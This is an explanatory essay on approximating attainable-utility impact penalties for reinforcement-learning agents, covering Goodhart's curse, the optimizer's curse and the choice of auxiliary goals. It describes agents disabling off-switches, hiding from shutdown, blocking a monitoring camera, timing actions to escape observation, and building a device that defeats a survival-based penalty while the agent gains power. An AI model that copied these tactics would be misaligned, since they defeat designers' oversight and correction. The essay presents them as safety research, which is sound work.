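# Approximating an impact penalty for AI agents: Goodhart's curse and robustness to relative scale

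## What an impact penalty is and why it has to be approximated

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward, which is a score for what happens, and an AI agent learns by trial and error to make that score high. An impact measure is a number for how much an agent's action changes the world. Subtracting it from the reward gives an impact penalty, which is meant to make the agent do its task without disturbing its surroundings more than the task requires. Nobody can compute the more ambitious impact measures exactly, so a working agent has to use an estimate, which brings its own problems.

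The usual example is a robot that has to move a box from one side of a room to the other. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues (2016) put a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because going around it takes longer. The robot is optimising its reward correctly, but the designer left the vase out of that reward, which amounts to giving it no value. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but would also need one for shorting the electrical socket, one for damaging the walls, and one for everything else the robot could damage. Leike, Martic, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, judge that writing out all such constraints is laborious, brittle and unlikely to generalise.

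Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, explain the difficulty by splitting the reward in two. One part covers the task, and designers find it relatively easy to write, since the task is what they built the agent for. The other part covers how the agent should treat everything else, and to get it right a designer would have to anticipate whatever might go wrong outside the task. An impact penalty is a coarse substitute for that second part. It relies on the fact that people have already arranged most rooms, roads and offices to suit themselves, so that large changes tend to make things worse. In outline:

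training reward = designer's reward − λ × (distance from a baseline)

The baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent took some harmless course of action, usually doing nothing. The penalty weight λ sets how many points of reward the agent loses for each unit of change.

The penalty's effect then depends on how "distance" is defined. The obvious choice, comparing the room with how it looked at the start, works poorly because the agent would resist change from any source, including other people going about their business, as Amodei and colleagues point out. Distance also depends on how the programmer chose to describe the room. A spinning fan, for example, could count as either a constant feature or a constantly changing one.

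Alex Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) proposed a different kind of distance, based on how an action changes what an agent can still achieve rather than on the positions of objects. Making one paperclip leaves almost every other project possible, whereas turning the planet into paperclips rules out nearly all of them. Turner called this measure attainable utility preservation (AUP).

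### States, actions and attainable value

In the definition of AUP, a state *s* is a full description of the situation, which here means where the robot, the box and the vase are. In each state the agent picks an action *a*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*, possibly with some randomness. *R(s,a)* is the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

Later rewards count for less. A reward that arrives *k* steps from now enters the sum multiplied by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the total of all these discounted rewards is the return. The optimal action value *Q(s,a)* is the return that the agent can expect if it takes action *a* now and acts as well as possible from then on:

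Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

where E stands for the average over the chances of where the action leads. The formula assumes perfect behaviour from the next step onwards, an assumption that causes trouble further down.

Every reward function has its own *Q*, including ones the agent is not pursuing. For example, the attainable value of the watering goal is how well the box-carrying robot could water the plants if it dropped the box after this step and switched to watering with full skill. The symbol ∅ stands for the no-op, the action of doing nothing for one step.

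### The AUP reward

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, give the version of the measure that most later work starts from. The designer supplies a list of auxiliary goals, which are reward functions that serve only as measuring instruments. *Qᵢ* is the optimal action value for auxiliary goal *i*. The agent then trains on

R_AUP(s,a) = R(s,a) − (λ / Scale(s)) · Σᵢ | Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅) |

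*R(s,a)* is the ordinary task reward. The term inside the bars is the difference between how well the agent could pursue goal *i* after the action and how well it could after doing nothing for one step. The bars remove the sign, so a gain of ten counts the same as a loss of ten, and Σ sums these differences over all the auxiliary goals. Scale(*s*) is usually the total attainable value after doing nothing, and dividing by it turns the sum into a proportion.

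Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are two auxiliary goals, one that needs the vase and one that needs the robot at the far wall, each with an attainable value of 100 if the robot stands still. Walking through the vase takes the first to 0 and the second to 101. The absolute changes sum to 101, Scale is 200, and with λ at 0.67 (the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments) the penalty is about 0.34. A step to the side might shift each value by 1, for a penalty of less than 0.01. If delivering the box earns a reward of 1 and the detour adds five steps, the extra penalties and the delay together reduce the robot's return by around 0.05 at a γ of 0.996. This is less than the penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot goes round it. The designer doesn't have to specify that vases are good as long as one of the auxiliary goals would be spoiled by a broken vase.

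That goal need not resemble what the designer wants. Turner and colleagues argue that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals are linked. For example, spilt paint hinders every goal that needs a clean factory floor, and damage to an expensive machine hinders the production of everything that machine can make. An agent that preserves its ability to achieve arbitrary goals therefore tends to preserve its ability to achieve the correct one too, even when nobody has listed that goal.

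The penalty counts gains in what an agent can achieve as well as losses, even though gains could help it do what people want, because an agent can also gain by resisting correction. Suppose the designers are about to switch the agent off, and it can stop them by hiding in the factory. A switched-off agent can achieve nothing, so hiding raises the attainable value of almost every goal compared with doing nothing. If only losses counted, hiding would not be penalised. Turner and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from square to square. An agent using a variant of AUP that counted only losses disabled its off-switch, while one using the full version, which makes a longer comparison than the formula above, did not.

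Turner's 2018 essay gives a broader reason for counting gains. Some resources, such as money and computing power, help with nearly any goal, and an agent that gathers them gains power over everyone else. Counting gains penalizes this, but it also penalizes harmless improvements, and the formula can distinguish the two only by size.

### Four substitutions

The formula is already some way from the idea behind it, and a running agent is further away still. Four substitutions lie in between.

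**The penalty measures the agent's abilities instead of people's.** People mind losing their own ability to get what they want. Turner considered defining impact as that loss but rejected this as too complicated, and added that using the agent's own attainable values as a proxy gave more desirable behaviour. The proxy works as long as damage to people also changes what the agent could do, but some damage might not. For example, a robot that floods the flat downstairs may still be just as able to pursue any goal it could have pursued before from upstairs.

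**In practice, the penalty is approximated with a few goals.** The 2018 definition covers every computable utility function (a utility function scores whole histories, where a reward function scores single steps). This breadth makes it possible to prove that if an action changes how well the agent can achieve its own goal, it also changes how well the agent could achieve at least one other. But that other goal could be any computable one, and no real system can check them all. Turner and colleagues drew 30 goals at random by default and found that five were enough in their gridworlds. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used a single random goal in much larger worlds built on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. These are good results for avoiding ordinary side effects, but the theorem does not extend to a short list of goals, because an action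 can change how well the agent can achieve its own goal without changing how well it could achieve any goal on the list.

**Learned values replace optimal ones.** *Qᵢ* assumes perfect behaviour, which nobody can calculate outside very small worlds. The 2019 agents used Q-learning instead, so their penalty is a difference between two learned estimates. The agent keeps a table of these estimates. After each action, it moves that action's estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action, according to the same table.

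**One step of waiting replaces the whole plan.** In the 2018 definition, the agent waits out the rest of its plan before comparing outcomes. Suppose the plan is to open a door, cross the room and sit down. The impact of opening the door is found by comparing how well each auxiliary goal could still be achieved after opening the door and doing nothing for two steps with how well it could be achieved after doing nothing for three. The waiting gives slow consequences time to appear. Turner notes that Q-learning does not allow a comparison after more than one step of waiting, and the formula above compares immediately.

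An example from Turner and colleagues shows how much this last change can hide. The designers will shut the agent down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the agent is still running. If the agent disables the switch now, the attainable value is 1/(1−γ), which is 250 when γ is 0.996. If it does nothing for one step, the attainable value is γ/(1−γ), or 249, because *Q* is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal perfectly from the next step on, which means disabling the switch then. So the difference is 1, whereas a comparison with actually being off would have given 250.

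In the experiments, the agents that relied on the one-step comparison disabled the switch. The full version of AUP, which had a perfect model of the gridworld and could simulate waiting until the ninth step before comparing, did not. The variant that counted only losses had the same model and still disabled the switch, so the model alone was not enough. Few other environments come with a perfect model.

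The four substitutions introduce two kinds of error, estimation error and specification error. The exact penalty is the formula above with a settled list of goals and the true optimal values, while the estimated penalty is what the computer produces from learned values. Estimation error is the gap between the two. It shrinks with more experience and computation, and Turner and colleagues prove that Q-learning eliminates it in a finite world, given unlimited exploration and suitable learning rates. Specification error is the gap between the exact penalty and the impact that people care about. It comes from using a stand-in for human abilities, a short list of goals and a one-step comparison, and training cannot reduce it. For example, the off-switch calculation used exact values throughout, and its result was still 250 times too small.

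This distinction is a convention. Someone who takes the 2018 definition as the exact measure would call the short list of goals a sampling problem and the one-step comparison a crude approximation. Either way, the practical test is whether longer training on the same formula would help.

### The question Turner left open

Turner knew that he had not finished turning the definition into a running system. He ticked "plausibly efficient" on his list of desirable properties because learned values had recovered good behaviour in small worlds, but in the same entry he admitted that he did not know how to make the measure tractable while keeping its other properties. One of his open questions at the end was how best to approximate AUP "without falling prey to Goodhart's curse or robustness to relative scale issues".

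Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* defines Goodhart's curse as the tendency of a powerful optimiser, given a proxy for what people value, to seek out options whose value the proxy overstates. With an impact penalty, those are the plans whose impact the estimate understates. Yudkowsky distinguishes the agent's current estimate from the formal target it is estimating, and that target from what people truly value. Learning reduces estimation error by bringing the estimate closer to the target, but it does not correct specification error, where the target itself is wrong.

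Turner leaned towards thinking that inaccurate models would rarely permit high impact, because an agent with a terrible model of the world could not accomplish much unless someone had placed it next to something dangerous. That seems right for models that are inaccurate about most things. But it hardly applies to a model that is good enough to plan with and wrong about impact in a few places, because an optimiser needs to exploit only one of those errors to have a high impact.

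"Relative scale" has two meanings in this literature. Relative capability is how strong one part of a system is compared with another, in this case the planner that searches for high-scoring plans and the estimator that predicts their impact. Scott Garrabrant argues in *Robustness to Scale* that a design should not depend on such parts being similarly powerful, since a much stronger planner may find plans that exploit the estimator's weaknesses. Relative weight is how large the penalty is compared with the reward, and Lindner and colleagues mean this when they call λ a scale. Turner's essay links to Garrabrant's, so Turner is almost certainly asking about capability. Anyone who builds the agent also has to choose the weight, because even a perfect estimate of impact won't restrain the agent if λ is close to zero.

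## How optimisation selects plans whose impact is underestimated

Goodhart's curse builds on an older result from decision analysis. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that when someone estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate, that option will on average be worth less than its estimate. This holds even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that their errors average out to zero.

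In an illustration quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth zero, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation (roughly the typical size of an error) of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, even though the option it describes is worth zero. No estimate is biased on its own, but an option is more likely to come top if its error is positive.

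*Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives revised simulation results in which the expected disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, because the best option then tends to be chosen for its higher true value.

The effect is stronger when some estimates are much noisier than others. In Turner's example, a raffle winner can choose one prize from many. One prize is a book worth 10, which the winner estimates with a standard deviation of 1. The others are widgets worth 1 each, which the winner estimates with a standard deviation of 4. Adding more widgets makes the outcome worse. With ten widgets, the highest widget estimate averages about 7, so the winner usually takes the book. With a hundred it averages about 11, and with a thousand about 14, so the winner almost always takes a widget.

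Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is usually worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, IBM once paid its programmers by the line of code, which made the number of lines an even worse guide to how much useful work they were doing. This kind of error appears because people have a reason to push the number up, and it has little to do with luck.

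Yudkowsky's *Goodhart's Curse* combines the two ideas. A proxy's errors include mistakes in its definition as well as random noise, and a search over many plans favours those whose scores are inflated by either. A more powerful AI searches more plans and can find smaller mistakes. It can do this just by looking for very high scores, which are unusually common among plans that the proxy overrates.

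### The arithmetic for a penalty

Because the agent subtracts the penalty from a plan's score, the dangerous errors are the ones that make the estimated impact too small. Even if an estimator were unbiased over all the plans an agent might consider, its estimate for the plan the agent picks would tend to be too low.

Suppose an agent compares plans with the same reward and the same exact penalty, and each estimated penalty has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 0.1. (These numbers are invented, and the calculations in this example and the next illustrate standard properties of the normal distribution, not published results.) The agent picks the plan with the lowest estimate. On average, that estimate understates the plan's penalty by about 0.15 for 10 plans, 0.25 for 100 and 0.32 for 1,000. In the earlier example of the robot and the vase, the penalty for walking through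 the vase was about 0.34, so the average error from searching over 1,000 plans is nearly as large as that penalty.

An error of this size matters most when harmful plans greatly outnumber harmless ones. If the robot compares one route through the vase with one route round it, and both earn the same reward, it picks the wrong one less than 1% of the time. If it compares a thousand routes through the vase with one route round it, it breaks the vase a little under half the time. This case is pessimistic, because a thousand routes through the same vase would share most of their errors, making the search less likely to find one whose impact is badly underestimated. Yudkowsky lists correlated noise among the conditions that make Goodhart's curse milder.

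A designer could easily miss this bias by testing the estimator on a random sample of plans, where its errors would average zero. The bias exists only among the plans that the agent chose. Training a second estimator on separate data and applying it to the chosen plan could expose the bias. The second estimator's errors had no influence on the choice, so with 1,000 plans its estimate should be about 0.32 higher than the first's on average. But this only works for errors that the two estimators don't share. If the exact penalty leaves out something people care about, both estimators will leave it out too.

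Plans usually differ in reward and in true impact as well. Let *r* be a plan's reward, *p* its exact penalty before weighting and *e* the error in the estimate, each relative to the average plan. The agent picks the plan with the highest

score = r − λ(p + e)

Suppose *r*, *p* and *e* are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations τ, ρ and σ. The standard deviation of the score is then √(τ² + λ²ρ² + λ²σ²). On average, the best of *n* plans scores m_n times this amount above the mean, where m_n is the expected maximum of *n* draws from a standard normal distribution. This maximum is about 1.54 for 10 draws, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

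With normal distributions, reward, exact penalty and error each contribute to this lead in proportion to their share of the score's variance (the square of its standard deviation). The error's share is λ²σ² divided by the total. Multiplying the lead by that share, and then dividing by λ to get back to units of unweighted penalty, gives

expected understatement = λσ² · m_n / √(τ² + λ²ρ² + λ²σ²)

The table uses τ = ρ = 1, σ = 0.5 and 1,000 plans. It compares the chosen plan with the average one.

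| Penalty weight λ | Reward above average | Estimated penalty below average | Exact penalty below average | Understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.22 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 2.70 | 2.16 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 3.61 | 2.89 | 0.72 |

A heavier penalty lowers the true impact here, but it also selects more strongly for plans whose impact is underestimated. As λ rises from 0.1 to 10, the true reduction in the penalty and the understatement both grow about ninefold. For every value of λ, a fifth of the apparent reduction comes from estimation error, because the error accounts for a fifth of the variance in the estimated penalty. A more accurate estimator would reduce that fraction.

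Going from a thousand plans to a million raises m_n only from 3.24 to 4.86, which makes the understatement 50% larger. If every error in an impact estimate were independent normal noise, an agent could therefore search very hard and still choose a plan with fairly low impact. The worry about powerful optimisers depends on other kinds of error.

### Four ways for the estimate to fail

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms by which optimising a measure can break its connection with the goal. The calculations above illustrate the *regressional* mechanism, in which selecting for a measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal. For example, a robot choosing among a thousand routes would pick the one whose penalty looks smallest because of random errors in the learned values. Manheim and Garrabrant regard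 this effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the *extremal* variant, optimisation pushes the world into a region where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. This can happen when the model is too simple. Suppose an estimator was trained on collisions involving robots moving at walking pace. Damage rises with the square of speed, but a straight line fits these slow collisions well enough, so the estimator learns that damage is proportional to speed. A planner rewarded for quick deliveries will choose high speeds, where the estimator predicts far less damage than a collision would cause.

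Another cause is a change of regime. For example, a shelf may bend slightly under each of the first ten boxes and collapse under the eleventh. An estimator could perfectly fit every observation of up to ten boxes and still fail to predict the collapse.

The *causal* variant arises when an action changes the link between the measure and the goal. Suppose the designers estimate impact from a ceiling camera, and in all their data the room was unchanged whenever the picture was. If a robot parks a tall trolley in front of the lens, the picture will stay the same whatever the robot does behind the trolley. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that this can happen even if nobody was uncertain about or misunderstood how the measure and the goal were related. More footage from an unblocked camera would not fix it. AUP has loopholes of this kind, in which the agent interferes with its own future abilities.

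In the *adversarial* variant, someone with different goals exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant include the "cobra effect" in this variant, named after a story about colonial India in which the authorities paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed them. In their model of the effect, a regulator adds its own metric to the agent's existing goal. An impact penalty has the same form, since a designer adds it to a task reward.

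Suppose the designers estimate a delivery robot's impact from tenants' complaints, using data from evening deliveries, when the tenants were at home. A robot rewarded for deliveries and penalised for complaints could switch to midday, when nobody is there to see it scrape the walls. The designers never varied the hour, so they could not tell from their data that it affected complaints.

### When over-optimising does harm

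A plan whose impact turns out to be greater than estimated may still be the best choice available. *Goodhart's Curse* credits Garrabrant with an example in which a goal and its proxy follow a joint normal distribution with a positive correlation. The option with the highest proxy score will have a value on the goal that falls short of that score, but picking it is still the best strategy. The table above shows the same thing, since the chosen plan always had less impact than the average plan.

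Stuart Armstrong argues in *All I know is Goodhart* that if an agent believes its proxy's error is equally likely to run in either direction, the errors cancel in its expectations and the best it can do is maximise the proxy. For optimisation to be worse than some default policy, the proxy has to overestimate the value of the optimised plan more than it overestimates the value of the default.

An impact penalty has this kind of asymmetry built in. Doing nothing is the baseline, so its exact and estimated penalties are both zero, but the estimate for any other plan can be wrong. If a search finds a plan with an estimated penalty of zero, the plan's exact penalty may be higher than that of doing nothing, but it cannot be lower.

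How bad this can get depends on the tail of the estimate's error, which is how quickly errors become rare as they get larger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) find this in *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, where they write the measure as the goal plus a discrepancy and ask what happens to the goal when an optimiser keeps only the options with the highest measured scores. For an impact penalty, the goal would be the reward minus the weighted exact penalty, and the discrepancy would be λ times the amount by which the estimate understates the penalty.

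When errors are normally distributed, very large ones are so rare that the measure stays useful under extreme selection. The correlation between measure and goal among the top options falls towards zero, but extremely slowly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate that it persists until the optimiser keeps less than a fraction of about exp(−1/(2ε²)) of the options, where ε is the standard deviation of the discrepancy divided by that of the goal. If ε is 0.1, that is about one option in 5 × 10²¹.

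If the tail is somewhat thicker (an exponential distribution) and the goal cannot exceed some maximum, the goal eventually plateaus and further optimisation raises only the measured score. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this the weak form of Goodhart's law.

In the strong form, further optimisation does harm. This happens when the discrepancy follows a power law, where doubling the size of an error makes it rarer only by a fixed factor, so enormous errors still occur. If the goal has a maximum, the value achieved first rises as the optimiser becomes more selective, then falls back to the average for options picked at random.

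This happens because a poor option needs a larger error than a good one to reach a high score. When errors follow a power law, those that exceed a threshold tend to overshoot it by an amount proportional to the threshold. The poor options that reach a high score therefore overshoot it by more than the good ones and rank above them. If the goal also follows a power law, the outcome depends on which tail is thicker. If the error's tail is sufficiently thinner than the goal's, the measure remains an excellent guide to the goal.

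A high overall correlation gives little protection against thick tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results suggest that with a correlation of 0.99, it may be counterproductive to select more strictly than the top 14% of options. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. An impact estimator that agreed this closely with the exact penalty on ordinary plans would be remarkable, and an agent picking the best of far more than a hundred plans would be selecting more strictly than the top 1%.

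The AUP penalty is a sum of absolute values and cannot go below zero, so an estimate can never understate a plan's penalty by more than the penalty itself. Huge understatements are possible only if some plans have a huge impact and the estimator gives them a low score. The impact estimate therefore has a short tail if the most destructive thing a robot can do is break a vase, but the tail may be very long if the agent can start a fire or send instructions to other machines. El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly suggest that the damage from optimising a measure may depend mostly on how bad the worst outcomes can be, though they call this part of their discussion speculative.

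Most of their theorems also assume that the size of the discrepancy is unrelated to how good the option is. This assumption probably fails for impact, because an estimator will have had few examples of high-impact plans and is likely to be least reliable about them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the discrepancy averages zero and has the same variance at every value of the goal, but has thicker tails where the goal's value is lower. In this case, the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter.

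El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a recommendation system that suggests content to a user whose preferences drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The measure uses the same formula as the true goal, except that the number governing how easily the user's preferences drift is wrong by a factor of ten. Over 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. The best algorithm scored 56,539 on the true goal, while the algorithm with the highest measured score got only 986 on it. This toy example shows how a model that is right about almost everything can lead an optimiser to a very bad choice, though El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't offer it as proof that the same happens in practice.

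A measure can also fail without any randomness, by leaving things out. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) uses a model that Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. In this model, the state of the world is a list of features, such as how much happiness and beauty there is. True utility depends on all of the features, but the proxy depends on only some of them. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one feature means less of another.

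In this model, if an optimiser settles on a state that maximises the proxy, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest possible value. Otherwise the optimiser could lower an omitted feature further and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes.

That need not be a disaster. In one of Neth's examples, true utility is *x* + *y*, the proxy is *x* alone, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. Maximising *x* gives an *x* of about 4.25 and a *y* of 0. True utility falls from 6 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 3 of each, but rises from 4 to about 4.25 for someone who started with 2 of each.

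Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had proposed a mathematical condition for harm called compactness. Neth finds it too weak in one way, since it guarantees harm only if the omitted features can fall far enough, and too strong in another, since it excludes any utility function that sets a limit on how bad things can get. He proposes two replacements:

- **Minimal Balance** holds if every best possible state keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then cannot give the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present.
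- **Actual Balance** holds if some omitted feature is above its minimum today, and every state in which it is at its minimum is worse than today. Maximising the proxy then eventually leaves things worse than leaving them alone would have.

Actual Balance is the more relevant condition for an impact penalty, whose purpose is to stop an agent from making things worse than if it had done nothing. The omitted features are those that neither the task reward nor any auxiliary goal depends on. Suppose one of them is the state of a flowerbed, and that no number of extra deliveries by the robot could make up for ruining it. If the robot always has more deliveries to make, it will drive across the flowerbed whenever this saves time, because it can use that time to earn more reward.

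A robot with only one box to deliver gains much less from the extra time, so it has less reason to sacrifice the flowerbed. Neth's results also describe only the long-run outcome of optimisation, not how soon the harm begins. He notes that optimising a proxy often improves things for a while.

### Whether a trained agent optimises its reward

All of this assumes that something selects plans by their scores. Turner himself now doubts that this is a good description of most agents trained by reinforcement learning. On his account, reward is a signal that changes the agent's network during training and makes whatever computations led to the reward more likely to recur. The trained network then acts on the habits and aims that this process has built up, and those need not include getting reward. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* restates the claim more narrowly: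 running a policy that came out of current training methods does not necessarily mean running a system that acts to maximise its reward function. (A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses actions.)

If this is right, it weakens the case for Goodhart's curse in such agents. A robot trained with an impact penalty would have learned to walk round vases. It would not consult the impact estimator when it entered a new room, so it would not look for objects whose destruction the estimator underestimates.

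The objection doesn't apply to systems that search for high-scoring options when they act. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, an online discussion of Turner's claim, gives two examples. One is best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers, a second model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. This is the calculation above with *n* answers in place of *n* plans. The other is AlphaZero, a program for Go and other board games, which simulates future moves and favours those with the highest estimated chance of winning. One participant adds that Turner made his claim only about model-free methods, which train an agent without giving it a model of the world to plan with.

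AUP agents are mostly exposed to this selection effect. In the 2018 definition, the agent compares whole plans by their penalised utility. The 2019 Q-learning agents did not plan ahead, but at each step they normally took the action with the highest learned value, so they also selected among noisy estimates, though only a few at a time.

Even agents that don't search when they act were shaped by a search during training. In *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*, Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2022) define "optimising" a proxy as running a search process, whether or not it reaches an optimum. Their definition includes stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network in small steps. Yudkowsky likewise argues that following the gradient of a flawed estimate selects from a large space of policies and amplifies errors that make policies look better than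 they are.

Suppose a robot in training sometimes cuts a corner and scuffs a doorframe, and the estimator gives scuffed doorframes no penalty. Cutting the corner saves time, which earns slightly more reward, so each update makes the robot a little more likely to do it. The finished policy cuts corners even though it contains no representation of the estimator or its error. Turner's account of reward describes this process well, but the process still produces behaviour whose impact is underestimated.

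Neth cites evidence that training leads current language models to exploit flaws in how their coding and problem-solving work is scored. Turner agrees that this happens but distinguishes it from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. The distinction matters less for an impact penalty than it might seem, because the agent breaks the vase in both cases.

His point limits the scope of the effect. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent has tried. If the estimator badly underestimates the impact of an elaborate plan that never came up in training, a planner with a good model might find that plan, but a policy without a planner would not. For such a policy, the effective number of plans therefore depends on how long the training was and how widely the agent explored, and nobody knows how to determine that number from a training run.

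Training may also produce a planner. A participant in *When is reward ever the optimization target* illustrates this with a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever and keeps pulling it after the designers move the reward to the right one. A network that receives its past rewards as input, and has trained through many such switches, pulls the wrong lever a few times and then changes over without further training. The method that trained both networks involves no planning, but the second network has learned to switch to whichever lever gives the reward.

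An agent like the second network, trained with an impact penalty and given the penalised reward as an input, could adapt to estimator errors it had never met in training. A network is more likely to learn simple habits from short training on a narrow task, and more likely to learn to plan from long training across many changing tasks. Goodhart's curse therefore applies in full to agents that choose by explicit search. It applies to heavily trained policies within the range of behaviour their training explored, and beyond that range if they have learned to search. Turner's objection largely succeeds for policies trained only a little against the penalty.

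## Choosing the auxiliary goals and the baseline

Lindner and colleagues divide the design of an impact penalty into three choices: the baseline, the deviation measure and the penalty weight λ. The deviation measure turns the difference from the baseline into a number, and in AUP it consists mainly of the auxiliary goals. The weight comes last because no weight can correct a penalty that measures the wrong thing.

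Mistakes in the baseline or the auxiliary goals are specification errors, so better estimates won't fix them. Better knowledge can even make things worse, because several of the exploits described below only work for an agent that predicts the world very well.

### Telling good changes from bad ones

Many deviation measures share one form:

deviation = Σₓ wₓ · f( Vₓ(baseline state) − Vₓ(actual state) )

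Each *x* is a source of value, such as an auxiliary goal. Vₓ is how much of it the agent could attain from a given state, wₓ is its weight, and *f* determines how a difference in Vₓ counts. AUP weights all its goals equally and uses the absolute value for *f*. Relative reachability, an earlier measure by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues, counts the states the agent could have reached from the baseline but no longer can, so it penalises only losses.

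A measure based only on the size of a change can favour the wrong plan. In an example from Lindner and colleagues, an AI system running a chemical plant is rewarded for output and penalised for the mass of waste it releases, relative to an idle plant. The penalty favours a reaction that produces a little waste, most of it toxic, over one that produces more waste, all of it harmless. Adjusting λ doesn't help, because a high value stops production altogether and a lower one leaves that preference in place. The same penalty would discourage the system from removing carbon dioxide from the air, even if it could do so at no cost.

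To add goals that distinguish oxygen from toxic waste, the designers would have to write down what matters outside the task, and an impact penalty was meant to make that unnecessary. Turner instead looked for auxiliary goals that require no knowledge of human values.

### Random goals and survival

Random goals are the simplest option. Turner suggests in *Towards a New Impact Measure* that they would work for advanced agents. Power helps with almost any goal, so even an arbitrary list would be enough to detect a large gain in power. For weaker agents, he expects goals loosely related to the surroundings to work better. For a factory robot, these could be goals related to cleaning and stacking pallets.

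Even an infinitely long list of auxiliary goals can fail to penalize anything, though. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, described a world in which broken vases and flowerpots stay broken. Each auxiliary goal puts some weight on intact vases and some on intact flowerpots, and there are infinitely many ways to set the two weights. If all the vases and flowerpots are already broken when the agent starts, every one of these goals has an attainable value of zero whatever the agent does, so no action ever incurs a penalty. The length of the list matters less than whether its goals depend on different things.

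If random goals work because they track power, a designer could try to measure power directly. One candidate is the survival goal from the earlier off-switch calculation, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is running. An agent that gathers resources, evades shutdown or takes over the world is better able to stay switched on, so its attainable survival value rises and it is penalised. Turner thought that this goal alone would seem to penalise all the classic AI catastrophe scenarios if the comparison allowed a week of waiting after each action.

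He also found a way round it. The agent could build a machine that watches for signs that the agent is trying to maximise survival, and limits it to the survival value it had at the start if any appear. The agent can then gain as much power as it likes for its actual task. Suppose its attainable survival value is 100 at the start and, without the machine, would be 1,000 after it takes control of the power supply. Attainable survival value is what the agent would get by pursuing survival, and the machine would hold it to 100 if it tried, so the measured change is zero.

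This is an example of the causal variant of Goodhart's law. The same trick works against a list of random goals, as Turner later acknowledged. The device is harder to build because it has to hold several attainable values constant instead of one, but the principle is the same.

### Using the agent's own reward

In 2020 Turner proposed closing this loophole by making the agent's own task reward *R* the only auxiliary goal. His argument starts from the conjecture that badly specified goals tend to end in catastrophe because they give an agent reasons to seek power. An agent seeks power to do better at its own goal, so if it is always penalized for becoming better able to achieve that goal, it no longer has a reason to seek power. A device that limited the agent's ability to earn *R* would also limit its ability to achieve its own goal.

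Turner arrived at his final formula in steps. Let *V(s)* be the attainable value of the task reward from state *s*, which is the highest *Q(s,a)* available there. Let *s_a* be the state after action *a*, and *s_∅* the state after one step of doing nothing. The starting point is the usual AUP penalty with a single auxiliary goal:

(1) λ · | Q_aux(s,a) − Q_aux(s,∅) | / Q_aux(s,∅)

**Equation 2** replaces the auxiliary goal with the task reward:

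(2) λ · | Q_R(s,a) − Q_R(s,∅) | / Q_R(s,∅)

The agent maximises the penalised reward, which is *R* minus a penalty that is never negative. Turner points out that the most the agent can attain of the penalised reward therefore never exceeds the most it can attain of *R*. This limits how far its ability to earn the penalised reward can grow while its ability to earn *R* stays flat. That ability can still rise to the limit, which Turner noted but did not consider a serious problem.

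**Equation 3** leaves out the immediate reward. *Q* includes whatever the agent earns on the current step, so equation 2 penalises the robot for delivering a box even if the delivery changes nothing else. Comparing only the states that follow removes this charge:

(3) λ · | E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)] | / Q_R(s,∅)

The researcher Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to grab as much reward as possible in a single step, because equation 3 no longer penalises that.

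**Equation 4** changes what the penalty is divided by. The denominator in equation 3 grows as the agent becomes more powerful, which shrinks the penalty when it is needed most. Turner also thought that the last gains in attainable value were the dangerous ones. An agent might go from 50% to 90% of the maximum by being more useful to its designers, but going from 90% to 99% probably means taking power away from people. And a superintelligent agent may have a very high attainable value even when it is locked in a box, because it could probably get out, so its attainable value might never change by much. Equation 4 divides by how much the agent would lose by doing nothing for a step:

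(4) λ · | E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)] | / ( V(s) − Q_R(s,∅) )

If that loss is zero, doing nothing is already optimal, and the agent does nothing.

**Equation 5** penalises only increases:

(5) λ · max( E[V(s_a)] − E[V(s_∅)], 0 ) / ( V(s) − Q_R(s,∅) )

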